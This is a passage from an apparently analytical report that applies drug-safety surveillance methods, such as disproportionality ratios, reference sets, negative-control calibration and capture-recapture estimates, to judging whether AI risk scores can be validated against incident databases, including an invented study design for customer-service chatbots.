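Publicity can increase reports without any change in the drug. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that German reports on methylphenidate and atomoxetine, two drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, peaked in 2013, and suggests that published safety warnings may have stimulated the peak. The warnings may have led doctors to report reactions they would previously have ignored, or to blame the drugs for unrelated problems, and the number of reports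 alone can't distinguish the two.

Litigation has a similar effect. De lists media attention and class actions among the factors that influence reporting, and the heartburn drug Zantac attracted a lot of both. The FDA asked companies to withdraw it in 2020 because it could contain a probable carcinogen, and tens of thousands of users sued. Zantac has 356,186 reports in Lakhan's count, more than the widely used diabetes drug metformin, but that doesn't by itself show that Zantac is riskier.

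A change in the rules can have an even larger effect. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided the number of reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions, so growth in the number of patients cannot explain a rise in this rate.

| Year | Reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.1 |
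| 2017 | 5.6 |
| 2018 | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 12.6 |
| 2021 | 10.1 |

The total reporting rate more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, most likely because the EU began requiring companies in November 2017 to also send non-serious reports to EudraVigilance. The rate of serious reports stayed at about 3 per 10,000 until 2020, while non-serious reports from consumers multiplied. Anyone who looked only at the total, even adjusted for exposure, might have concluded that German medicines had become twice as dangerous.

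Publicity may also have reduced reporting in 2021, when the number of reports fell. Dubrall and colleagues note that health professionals may have prioritized reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, which the study excluded, and had less time to report reactions to other drugs.

### Duplicates

Several people can report the same reaction, and several companies can find it in the same journal article. EMA staff now search the medical literature for companies, partly to stop each one from entering a separate report of the same case.

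Attempts to improve the data can also create duplicates. According to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*, companies downloaded reports from the database, reworked them and resubmitted them without new information from the original source. A senior regulator told them to stop. Exact copies are fairly easy to find, but a reworked report may differ enough from the original that it seems to describe a different patient.

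### Comparing shares instead of counts

Because they seldom know how many people use a drug, drug safety researchers often compare reports with other reports. Disproportionality is a comparison of how large a share of one drug's reports an event makes up with its share among all other drugs' reports. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports:

| | Reports naming event Y | Other reports | All reports |
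|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

Event Y appears in 10% of the reports on drug X and in about 1% of the reports on other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = (20 / 200) / (100 / 9,800) = 9.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares reports that name Y with reports that don't:

ROR = (20 / 180) / (100 / 9,700) = 10.8

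Neither formula includes the number of users. Exposure to drug X scales the 20 and the 180 by the same factor, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. Any reluctance to report that applies equally to all of X's side effects also cancels out. The ROR also cancels out a general tendency to report Y more readily than other events, if that tendency is the same for every drug.

The next table changes the reporting in four ways while leaving the actual harm alone.

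| What changes | Drug X: reports of Y / all reports | Other drugs: reports of Y / all reports | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 / 200 | 100 / 9,800 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Half of all X's reports go missing | 10 / 100 | 100 / 9,800 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| People report Y twice as often for every drug | 40 / 220 | 200 / 9,900 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Publicity doubles only X's reports of Y | 40 / 220 | 100 / 9,800 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
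| Another drug gains 1,000 reports of Y | 20 / 200 | 1,100 / 10,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Halving all of X's reports does not change either ratio. This is the method's great advantage over raw counts, which would make it look as though the harm had halved. The ratios do become less precise, and the 95% interval around the PRR widens from 6.2–15.5 to 5.3–18.2.

Publicity about one drug and one event distorts the PRR because it increases the 20 reports that name Y but not X's other 180. A newspaper story linking X with Y could raise the PRR from 9.8 to 17.8. The interval would then run from 12.7 to 25.1, which excludes the original value, so the extra reports would make a wrong answer look more certain. Duplicates distort the PRR in the same way if companies resubmit mainly the reports that name Y, but not if they resubmit all of X's reports equally often.

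### How one drug can hide another's signal

The last row of the table shows masking, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* lists among the known biases of FAERS. In that row, another drug becomes notorious for Y and gains 1,000 reports of Y. Y now makes up about 10% of the reports on all drugs other than X, the same share as in the reports on X, so the disproportion disappears even though X is as dangerous as before.

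Publicity about one drug can prompt reports that hide a side effect of another. If many of Zantac's reports name cancer, for example, they raise cancer's share of the background and make a link between cancer and a newer drug harder to see. Leaving Zantac out of the comparison restores the original ratio, but an analyst has to suspect the problem first.

### A signal to investigate

Even without any reporting bias, a disproportion does not measure risk. Two invented drugs with equally complete reporting show why, using the same 9,800 reports for comparison:

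| | Drug V | Drug W |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million |
| Reports of Y | 20 | 20 |
| Reports of other events | 180 | 1,980 |
| PRR for Y | 9.8 | 0.98 |

Both drugs cause Y equally often, and W causes far more harm of other kinds. But only V stands out, because its users have so few other problems to report. A PRR of 9.8 therefore does not mean that V's users are 9.8 times as likely to suffer Y. The ratio also doesn't measure how common Y is, since it would be the same whether V had 10,000 users or 100 million.

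*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, warns against using these analyses to establish causes, calculate incidence or rank risks, because this can cause unjustified alarm. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* says reports are suitable for generating hypotheses but not for testing them. Validating a risk score is a test, so the warning applies to using voluntary incident records for that purpose.

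In drug safety, a large disproportion can lead to a signal, which EMA defines as information on one or more observed reactions that a medicine may have caused and that warrant further investigation. Staff then read the individual reports and look for other evidence. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. EMA had validated 33 of these and national authorities the rest. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were still under assessment.

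The remaining one concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Reports described elderly people who needed hospital treatment after vaccination, and the analysis of EudraVigilance was central to the assessment. The European Commission then triggered a formal review of the vaccine. To do so, it needed enough evidence to justify investigating the question, but not an estimate of the incidence.

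## How drug safety tests its own warning methods, and what carries over to AI

Drug regulators confirm only a small share of the potential signals they review. A method that raises too many false alarms wastes staff time, and one that misses real reactions leaves patients at risk. To measure both kinds of error, researchers test a method on a reference set, which is a collection of drug and event pairs for which they already know, from other evidence, whether the drug causes the event. The reports are only the input to the method, and researchers check its output against the reference set.

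### How researchers build a reference set

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research programme, built one of the best-known reference sets. It contains 165 drug-event pairs in which the drug causes the event and 234 in which it apparently does not, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. The pairs cover 181 drugs and four events: heart attack, acute liver injury, acute kidney injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The OMOP team drew candidates for the causal pairs from product labels and a published review. It used the medical literature only to narrow that list, according to *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*.

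EU-ADR, a European project, built a smaller set of 44 causal and 50 non-causal pairs covering ten events. It also produced a corpus of annotated abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. *Generalized enrichment analysis* tested a method that searches MEDLINE for side effects. It used the OMOP set instead of the EU-ADR corpus so that the method and its ground truth would not come from the same source.

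Pairs with no causal link, called negative controls, are harder to find than pairs with one. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* describes OMOP's negative controls as pairs with no evidence of a causal link, so some may have links that haven't been discovered. If 20 of the 234 negative controls were real side effects, a perfect method would flag all 20, and its measured false-alarm rate would be 8.5% instead of zero.

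*Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* uses a stricter rule. An event can be a negative control only if it is not a listed reaction for any drug in the same class. Amnesia is a listed reaction for the antibiotic moxifloxacin, but not for any antibiotic in another class, the macrolides.

Even very large reference sets contain few negative controls. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* covers 1,344 drugs and 4,485 reactions, or about six million possible pairs. It classifies 141,729 pairs as causal and only 2,330 as non-causal, leaving almost 98% unclassified. AI incident databases have the same imbalance because editors record harms, not systems that worked safely.

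### How accurate the methods are

Most tests report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen causal pair above a randomly chosen non-causal one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a review of methods that use health records, found that 16 of 19 studies with quantitative results reported AUC.

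In 2013 Rave Harpaz and others used the OMOP reference set to test the methods that regulators apply to American drug safety reports. The methods were reasonably accurate overall, but some of the set's four adverse events were easier to detect than others. In *Comparison of statistical signal detection methods within and across spontaneous reporting databases* (2015), Candore, Juhlin and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in seven databases. They found that none was best throughout and that the threshold for raising an alarm mattered a great deal.

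Researchers also test whether a method would have detected known drug reactions in time. Between September 2003 and March 2007, European regulators added 532 reactions to the product information of 191 medicines. In one study, researchers checked when a rule based on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have flagged the 405 most important ones. It would have flagged 217 (54%) before ordinary monitoring did, and 79 afterwards. The rule is clearly useful, but a regulator who relied on it alone would have missed the other 109 (27%), which it did not flag during the study.

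Small tests can be badly misleading. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* tested three methods for finding pairs of drugs that are harmful in combination. The AUCs were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.42, so none was much better than guessing. Earlier tests of these methods had used only a few known examples, in one case four harmful combinations and four harmless ones. A method that guesses at random has a 17% chance of reaching an AUC of at least 0.75 on a test of that size.

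### Why familiar side effects make a poor test

Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014), in *Zoo or Savannah?*, criticise reference sets made up of established side effects. They compare using these sets to practising zebra-spotting in a zoo. The animals are easy to find there, but the skill may be of little use in long grass. Regulators need methods that find reactions nobody has recognised yet, so Norén and colleagues want researchers to test methods on emerging reactions.

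Reporting also changes once a side effect is known, because warnings can lead to more reports and familiarity can later lead to fewer. A test on today's reports therefore does not show how the method would have performed before the warning.

*A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) offers a partial solution, a list of 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, along with 75 negative controls. Because each label change has a date, a researcher can test a method using only the reports available at the time. Some publicity may still have preceded the label change, so the earliest usable date is when doctors first suspected the link.

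A benchmark of famous AI failures would also be too easy. Almost any method would find that chatbots invent legal citations, because journalists have covered hundreds of such cases. A harder test would use only records from before the first widely reported case.

### Measuring false alarms with negative controls

Negative controls can also correct a method's stated error rate. Suppose an analyst calculates reporting odds ratios (RORs) for 200 negative controls and raises an alarm whenever the 95% interval lies entirely above 1. If chance were the only source of error, about five of the controls (2.5%) would raise false alarms. But reporting biases also affect the results. If 51 controls raise false alarms, the real false-alarm rate is about 25%, ten times the stated rate.

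Martijn Schuemie and others proposed a correction for this in 2014. The analyst uses the negative controls to estimate two features of the bias on a logarithmic scale: its average and how much it varies from pair to pair. A new result is then judged against both chance and bias:

calibrated z = (log ROR − average bias) / √(standard error² + spread of bias²)

In this example, the bias has an average of 0.2, which makes a typical ROR 22% too high, and a spread of 0.5. A new drug–event pair has an ROR of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.3.

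| | Allowing only for chance | Allowing for chance and bias |
|---|---|---|
| ROR | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 1.4–4.5 | 0.7–6.4 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The apparently strong result is now well within the range that bias and chance could produce. The side effect may still be real, but these reports are poor evidence for it.

The correction works only if the negative controls are subject to the same biases as the new pair. If a newspaper links one drug with one side effect, reports of that pair will rise while reports of the 200 controls stay the same. This seriously limits the method for AI, where publicity about particular products and harms is one of the main problems. Negative controls would be better at revealing routine mistakes. For example, a gun detector that uses only cameras cannot mistake the sound of a firework for a gunshot. If a database's coders often attributed false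 gunshot alarms to it, they would probably be confusing it with a sound-based system such as ShotSpotter.

### Do report ratios match measured risks?

A method can distinguish causal drug-event pairs from non-causal ones without measuring how large the risk is. The size of a risk is usually measured as relative risk, the rate of an event among people who take a drug divided by the rate among comparable people who don't. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argue that the ROR can estimate relative risk if researchers treat the reports as data for a case-control study. The other reports on a drug then indicate how many people use it. For this to work, the drug must neither cause nor prevent the comparison events, and people must be equally likely to report those events for every drug.

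Beau-Lejdstrom, Crook and colleagues, in *Comparing Spontaneous Report Disproportionality Measures to Estimates of Adverse Events*, cite an earlier European study that found a strong correlation for 15 confirmed side effects. That study calculated each PRR using only reports from before doctors had recognised the side effect, so later publicity could not inflate the ratio. Its best-fitting line was:

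ln(relative risk) = 0.203 + 0.463 × ln(PRR)

By this formula, a PRR of 2 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.7, and a PRR of 9.8 to about 3.5. The PRR therefore put the side effects in a roughly sensible order but exaggerated the differences between them. The researchers had started with 78 pairs and kept those with good evidence that the drug caused the side effect, so their formula cannot help an analyst who does not yet know whether a signal is real.

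Beau-Lejdstrom and colleagues chose 100 drugs at random and looked for trial results in Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from many studies. Only four drugs had usable results, which covered 81 drug–event pairs. The correlation between the reporting odds ratios in American reports and the odds ratios in trials was 0.22, but it varied widely between drugs.

| Drug | Main use | Patients in the Cochrane evidence | Correlation |
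|---|---|---|---|
| Roflumilast | Chronic lung disease | 12,654 | 0.78 |
| Paliperidone | Schizophrenia | 4,782 | 0.16 |
| Bupropion | Depression | 1,100 | 0.71 |
| Cycloserine | Tuberculosis | 48 | −0.12 |

Imprecise trial results may explain part of the weak agreement. A trial with 48 patients gives very imprecise estimates of side effects, and this noise lowers the correlation even when the reports are informative. Small trials cannot explain the result for paliperidone, though. The choice of pairs also matters, because the trials showed evidence of harm in only 16 of the 81. Among those 16 the correlation was again 0.22, but with so few pairs the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive.

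Other comparisons are also mixed. In 2021 Charles Khouri and others concluded that report ratios and risks from meta-analyses are correlated "in most cases". *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the correlations across this literature as moderate to weak, and as applying only to objective reactions that follow from a drug's known pharmacology and are not symptoms of the disease it treats. Pancreatitis in people taking diabetes drugs fails the last condition, because diabetes also raises the risk. According to the review, analysts can use the ratios to decide what to investigate first if there are no trials or epidemiological studies, provided that they account for the biases.

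Drug researchers have millions of reports and can compare them with randomised trials, yet in many cases they still find only loose agreement. A match between AI risk scores and the pattern of incident reports would therefore be modest evidence at best that the scores are valid.

### Judging whether the product caused the harm

Staff who follow up a signal also have to judge, report by report, whether the drug caused the event. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns this judgment into ten scored questions. Suppose a rash began after a patient took a drug (2 points), had no other likely cause (2), cleared up when the patient stopped taking it (1) and matched earlier conclusive reports (1). The total of 6 makes the drug a "probable" cause. A score of 9 or more is "definite", 1 to 4 is "possible", and 0 or less is "doubtful".

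The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, uses categories instead of points. Assessors rate a drug's role in a reaction as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two more categories cover cases that need further data and cases that nobody can assess. These two would suit AI incident databases, because many short press reports contain too little information to determine what the AI contributed.

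Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists assess 63 suspected reactions, first with only the definitions of the categories and weeks later with the scored questions. Agreement between pairs of assessors rose from 38–63% to 83–92%, and kappa from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86. The questions made assessors much more consistent, but there is still no gold standard for checking whether they are right. The scale gives no points for unknown answers, so incomplete reports tend to end up as "possible" whatever the real cause.

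AI errors are usually safer to reproduce than drug reactions. The Naranjo scale gives two points if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, but doctors can seldom justify trying this. An engineer could show a gun detector the same image of a crisp packet a thousand times without endangering anyone. If the vendor had kept the software version and its settings, this test would show whether the detector reliably mistakes the packet for a gun, but not whether the detector caused the armed search at Kenwood High School, where safety staff had already ruled out a weapon.

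### Products, vocabulary and duties to report

Reports about aspirin from different decades describe the same molecule, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the chatbot's name. Analysts then have to choose whether to count reports by product or by model version.

Suppose a database has 1,600 incidents, and 60 of them involve one chatbot. Six of those 60 concern self-harm, compared with 40 of the 1,540 incidents involving other products, so the PRR is 3.9. The chatbot would meet a common rule in drug safety, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Now suppose the 60 incidents come equally from five versions. If the six self-harm cases are spread evenly, each version has one or two, and none meets the rule. If all six come from one version, its PRR is 19, and the whole-product figure of 3.9 understates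 the problem. Analysts therefore need records that name the version, and enough of them to make the split worthwhile.

Drug safety also has a shared vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which gives every event a standard term. Using it still takes judgement, because a product label can put acute and subacute kidney injury under one heading while the dictionary separates them, but everyone can count the same terms. AI databases use several incompatible taxonomies. This is fairly easy to fix within a single database if its editors apply one scheme to all products, but harder when combining databases.

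The legal duties differ more, because drug companies in Europe have to report even non-serious side effects, while AI laws mostly cover only serious incidents. If AI companies reported only serious incidents, the data would lack the ordinary failures that disproportionality analysis needs for comparison.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act to all types of incident, with a common taxonomy. Reporting deadlines would range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Companies that disclosed near misses could receive some protection from liability. These reports would supply the missing background, although companies might interpret "incident" differently and regulators would have to process many trivial reports.

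Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, also support adverse-event reporting for AI. They argue that even perfectly designed rules cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on many reported problems without new powers over AI. They also discuss thresholds based on computing costs or the number of users. Either would skew comparisons between products, because companies below the threshold would have fewer recorded incidents.

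### Exposure, comparison products and follow-up studies

Regulators can estimate exposure to a drug from prescriptions or sales, as Dubrall and colleagues did in Germany, but a prescription does not show that the patient took the drug. AI developers could often measure exposure more accurately, because a chatbot's logs record every conversation. Outsiders have difficulty getting this data, since companies choose which usage figures to publish and how to define them.

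Drug researchers also have to decide which products to compare a drug with. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* gives the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal stands out when the drug is compared with all drugs, but could disappear when it is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart. The review recommends starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

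The same choice arises for a companion chatbot. Compared with all AI systems, it would stand out for self-harm even if it were safer than other chatbots, because the comparison includes systems such as driverless cars that don't talk with users about suicide. Comparing it only with other chatbots is fairer, but would hide a fault that they all share. A test of a risk score should therefore compare a system with those the score is meant to distinguish it from.

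Drug safety and AI differ most in follow-up studies. Once reports have raised a suspicion, drug researchers can check it in trials or in the health records of large populations. The painkiller rofecoxib shows why this is necessary. It raised the risk of heart attacks, and researchers who later reconstructed the case found that health records could have revealed this about four years before voluntary reports did. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Reports work better for rare events that drugs usually cause, such as certain severe skin reactions.

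Many AI harms, like heart attacks in drug safety, also occur without the suspected cause. People were refused loans and lost jobs and savings before AI, so a single case seldom looks suspicious. To find out whether an AI system makes these harms more common, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without it, using a bank's lending records or an employer's job applications. This comparison is easier for some AI systems than for drugs, because a company can assign users to different versions at random. But companies own most of the data, and outside researchers have no general equivalent of the health records that let them study a drug without its maker's help.

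### Phases instead of rates

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from the surveillance of infectious diseases. In an epidemic, health agencies seldom know the true number of infections, but they can often judge whether the outbreak is growing and choose their measures accordingly. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI harm:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident |
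| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate stays high |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

To assign a phase, the researchers correct incident counts for reporting delays, divide by exposure where they can, and adjust for media attention. They then classify each month by how far its value is above or below the series' average and by the recent trend.

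They tested this on self-driving cars, using California's compulsory collision reports as the ground truth. The method failed this test, which is the closest AI equivalent of the tests in drug safety. Phases based on the AI Incident Database (AIID) matched those based on the collision reports in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.06). The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. But even among the other 39, only 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance.

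The researchers conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the model's results as one input. As a demonstration, they used AIID reports and general knowledge of the industry to identify three turning points, including the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise in California. They say these were changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was. The team had also analysed the collision data, so the test was not blind, and a panel that had never seen those data would provide better evidence.

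Deepfakes have no official count to test against. The researchers used 296 AIID incidents and measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw counts did not surge until 2023.

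The rise persisted when the researchers changed their model's settings, so it is unlikely to be the product of one particular calculation. But all the versions used the same incident records and similar proxies. Bookmarks mainly reflect developers' interest and are a poor measure of how many fakes people make. Adjusting for searches could also remove part of a real increase, because people may search for deepfakes more when more people are harmed by them.

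The phase is also uncertain. The six-phase rules put deepfakes in "endemic and mitigated" from March 2022, but the researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had lastingly reduced the risk. The two labels have very different implications for a regulator deciding whether existing controls are enough, and the incident records alone could not show which was right.

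## How to design a validation study on incident records

Most tests of AI risk scores have used existing scores and records. A team that plans its study before the incidents happen can avoid some of the problems this causes and measure others. Suppose a consumer agency can inspect only some of the chatbots that banks, airlines and shops offer their customers, and wants to know whether a risk score would help it choose which ones to inspect. The study below and its results are invented, but they show the decisions the team would have to make.

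### The claim and the unit

The team starts by writing down a falsifiable claim: over the next two years, the 40 chatbots in the top half of the ranking will have at least twice as many harmful faults as the 40 in the bottom half. The agency chose a factor of two because a weaker score would not save enough inspections to be worth its cost. Because the claim is only about a ranking, the team doesn't need to know the reporting probability, as long as it is the same in both halves.

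The agency's purpose also determines what to count. Inspectors look for faults, so they would count one fault when a chatbot misquotes the refund rules to 3,000 customers, whereas an insurer would count 3,000 customers. The team counts each fault that first harmed a customer during the two years, where harm means losing money, private data, health or a service the customer was entitled to. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of recurring failures as an open problem in the field, so the team has no standard rule to copy and counts a fault again if it returns after a repair.

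The team needs about 68 recorded faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Editors of the AI Incident Database added only 365 incidents of every kind between November 2025 and July 2026, so press-based records of 80 ordinary chatbots would probably contain far fewer than that. The team will need a longer follow-up or additional sources.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out similar requirements for testing a different prediction, that failures of more automated systems are more likely to cause harm. They leave the study itself to others. They call for more than 500 incidents from several sectors, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. They also want data on all the deployments from which the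 incidents came, and expert coders whose agreement exceeds a kappa of 0.75. That target is demanding, since the two experts in the MIT pilot fell well short of it.

### Locking the scores

The team scores all 80 chatbots before the two years begin. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the file of scores, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single score. Outsiders can't read the scores from the hash, but they can later use it to verify that the scores are the original ones. The team keeps the scores secret because journalists and regulators might look harder for failures in chatbots they knew had high scores.

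The companies should not see their scores either. A company that learned of a high score might repair its chatbot and prevent the incidents the score predicted, which would make the score look wrong. But the assessors have an ethical duty to tell the company if they find a fault that could seriously hurt someone, and the protocol should specify in advance how the analysis will treat that chatbot.

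Some companies will replace the model behind their chatbot during the two years. The main analysis keeps the original score, because an agency that ranked chatbots once every two years would also be relying on scores from before the change. A second analysis stops counting a chatbot's faults when its model changes, which tests the score only on the product the assessors examined.

### Choosing the chatbots

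The team pairs each chatbot in the top half with one in the bottom half that has a similar number of conversations, works in the same language and industry, and had similar news coverage in the year before. It leaves stories about failures out of the coverage count, because matching on them would remove some of the differences in risk that the score is supposed to detect.

Companies have to supply their usage figures before the follow-up begins and agree to keep supplying them. Otherwise a company with many faults and few conversations could withdraw its figures once it saw the result.

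Pairing makes the comparison fairer, but the findings apply to fewer chatbots. Chatbots without a suitable match are excluded, and these will include the most famous ones. A good result would therefore support using the score for ordinary customer-service chatbots but not for ChatGPT.

### Rating the records

Someone who is not a rater removes the company and chatbot names from every source. At least two raters who have not seen the risk scores then decide separately whether each record meets the definition. If the team also wants to weight faults by severity, it may need about nine raters, judging by the rater agreement in the MIT pilot. The team can add negative controls, such as late parcels that no chatbot could have caused, to measure how often raters wrongly blame a chatbot.

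Raters may recognise a well-known case despite the missing names. The team can test for this by asking the raters to guess which half of the ranking each chatbot came from. If about half of the guesses are right, the raters probably could not tell the two groups apart.

### What would count against the score

The team publishes its decision rule along with the hash. The result supports the claim if the top half has at least twice as many faults and the 95% interval around the ratio lies above 1. It counts against the claim if the whole interval lies below 2. Any other result is inconclusive.

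| Faults in top half | Faults in bottom half | Ratio | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.8–5.0 | Supports the claim |
| 24 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.8–2.8 | Inconclusive |
| 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 | Counts against the claim |

These intervals treat each fault as independent, but a badly built chatbot may have five faults. The team should therefore calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole chatbots, which usually makes it wider.

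The score also has to predict faults better than a simpler alternative, such as counting last year's complaints about each chatbot. If the count worked equally well, the agency would have little reason to pay for a risk score. The protocol should therefore name the alternative ranking and require the team to publish the results for both rankings.

### How much unequal reporting would explain the result

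Suppose the team finds 60 faults in the top half and 20 in the bottom half. Pairing should have reduced differences in reporting, but it cannot guarantee that none remain. A tipping-point check shows how large a difference would be enough to change the conclusion:

true ratio = recorded ratio / (reporting probability in top half / reporting probability in bottom half)

| How many times as likely a top-half fault is to be recorded | True ratio of faults |
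|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |

If faults in high-scored chatbots are three times as likely to be recorded as those in low-scored ones, the apparent difference in risk disappears. The agency's claim fails at any reporting ratio above 1.5, because the true difference is then less than twofold. The table does not allow for chance. Since the lower end of the interval is 1.8, a reporting ratio of 1.8 would be enough to make it unclear whether the top half had more faults at all.

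Srivastava and Sah recommend a related figure, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both the score and the harm to explain the whole association. For a ratio of 3, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. It suits their question of whether automation causes harm. An agency that only wants to find faulty chatbots can use a score that predicts faults through some other factor, but unequal reporting would still mislead it.

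### Estimating missed faults from two lists

A second list of faults can help to establish whether reporting really was unequal. Suppose the incident databases contain 60 faults in high-scored chatbots, complaints to the agency reveal 80, and 20 faults are on both lists. The databases therefore contain a quarter of the faults that customers complained about. If they also contain a quarter of all the other faults, the total is:

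estimated total = 60 × 80 / 20 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 different faults, so an estimated 120 more are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from roughly 170 to 300, around the estimate of 240.

The team then makes the same calculation for the bottom half:

| | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in incident databases | 60 | 20 |
| Faults in complaints | 80 | 84 |
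| Faults on both lists | 20 | 7 |
| Estimated total | 240 | 240 |
| Share of faults in the databases | 25% | 8.3% |

In this case the score has failed. Both halves have about 240 faults, and the databases are three times as likely to include a fault from the top half, which is exactly the tipping point. The estimate for the bottom half is rough because it depends on an overlap of only seven, but the two halves also have similar numbers of complaints, which supports the same conclusion.

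The method assumes that being on one list does not make a fault more likely to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same news violate this assumption. Suppose there were 600 faults and journalists covered 240 of them. If each database included its own random selection of those stories, the estimate would be about 240, the number of faults that made the news, instead of 600. Combining the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC or the OECD's monitor would have this flaw, which is why the team uses complaints.

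The estimate can also be too high. Customers who get their money back through an agency have less reason to talk to a journalist, so fewer faults appear on both lists. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the team failed to match five of the 20 faults that appear on both lists, the estimate would rise from 240 to 320.

Some industries have many sources of incident records to compare. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe US records of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, which cover an estimated 91% of such collisions. One reporting system supplies most of the records, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

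### Bounds when the reporting probability is unknown

Without a suitable second list, the team can calculate the best and worst cases. Srivastava and Sah recommend this approach, which the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing outcomes. The calculation is easiest for the share of chatbots that had any harmful fault. Suppose the databases contain at least one fault for 24 of the 40 high-scored chatbots and for 12 of the 40 low-scored ones.

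| Assumption about chatbots with no recorded fault | Top half with a fault | Bottom half with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None had a fault | 60% | 30% |
| Up to a quarter had one | 60–70% | 30–48% |
| Any number had one | 60–100% | 30–100% |

With no assumption about missing records, the fault rate in the higher-scored half could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower to 70 points higher than in the lower-scored half, so the data cannot support the ranking. If at most a quarter of the chatbots without a record had a hidden fault, the higher-scored half must have the higher fault rate in this sample. The ranking would hold unless at least 12 of the 28 low-scored chatbots without a record had a hidden fault.

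The agency can test that assumption by inspecting ten of those 28, chosen at random, which would help the study more than another year of press reports. If thorough inspections found no faults, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about a quarter of the 28 have hidden faults.

### What a clean record proves

A chatbot with no recorded incidents may still cause harm. If none of its *n* conversations causes harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/*n*, because there is only about a 5% chance of seeing no events when we expect three. After 300,000 conversations without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000.

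This assumes that every harm would have been recorded. If the reporting probability is only 5%, three expected records correspond to 60 harms, and the limit rises to 60/*n*, or 1 in 5,000. In general:

upper limit = 3 / (*n* × reporting probability)

For harms that are hard to notice, the limit can become useless. In the earlier example of a biased credit model, the reporting probability was 0.024%. If the model made 10,000 decisions and all of them were harmful, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding no record, so finding none could not rule out that every decision was harmful.

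### Sources that do not depend on the press

All of these calculations work better with records that do not come from news coverage. But every other source has its own selection bias, and the people who could use the data for validation often cannot access it.

| Source | Who can see individual records | What replaces media selection |
|---|---|---|
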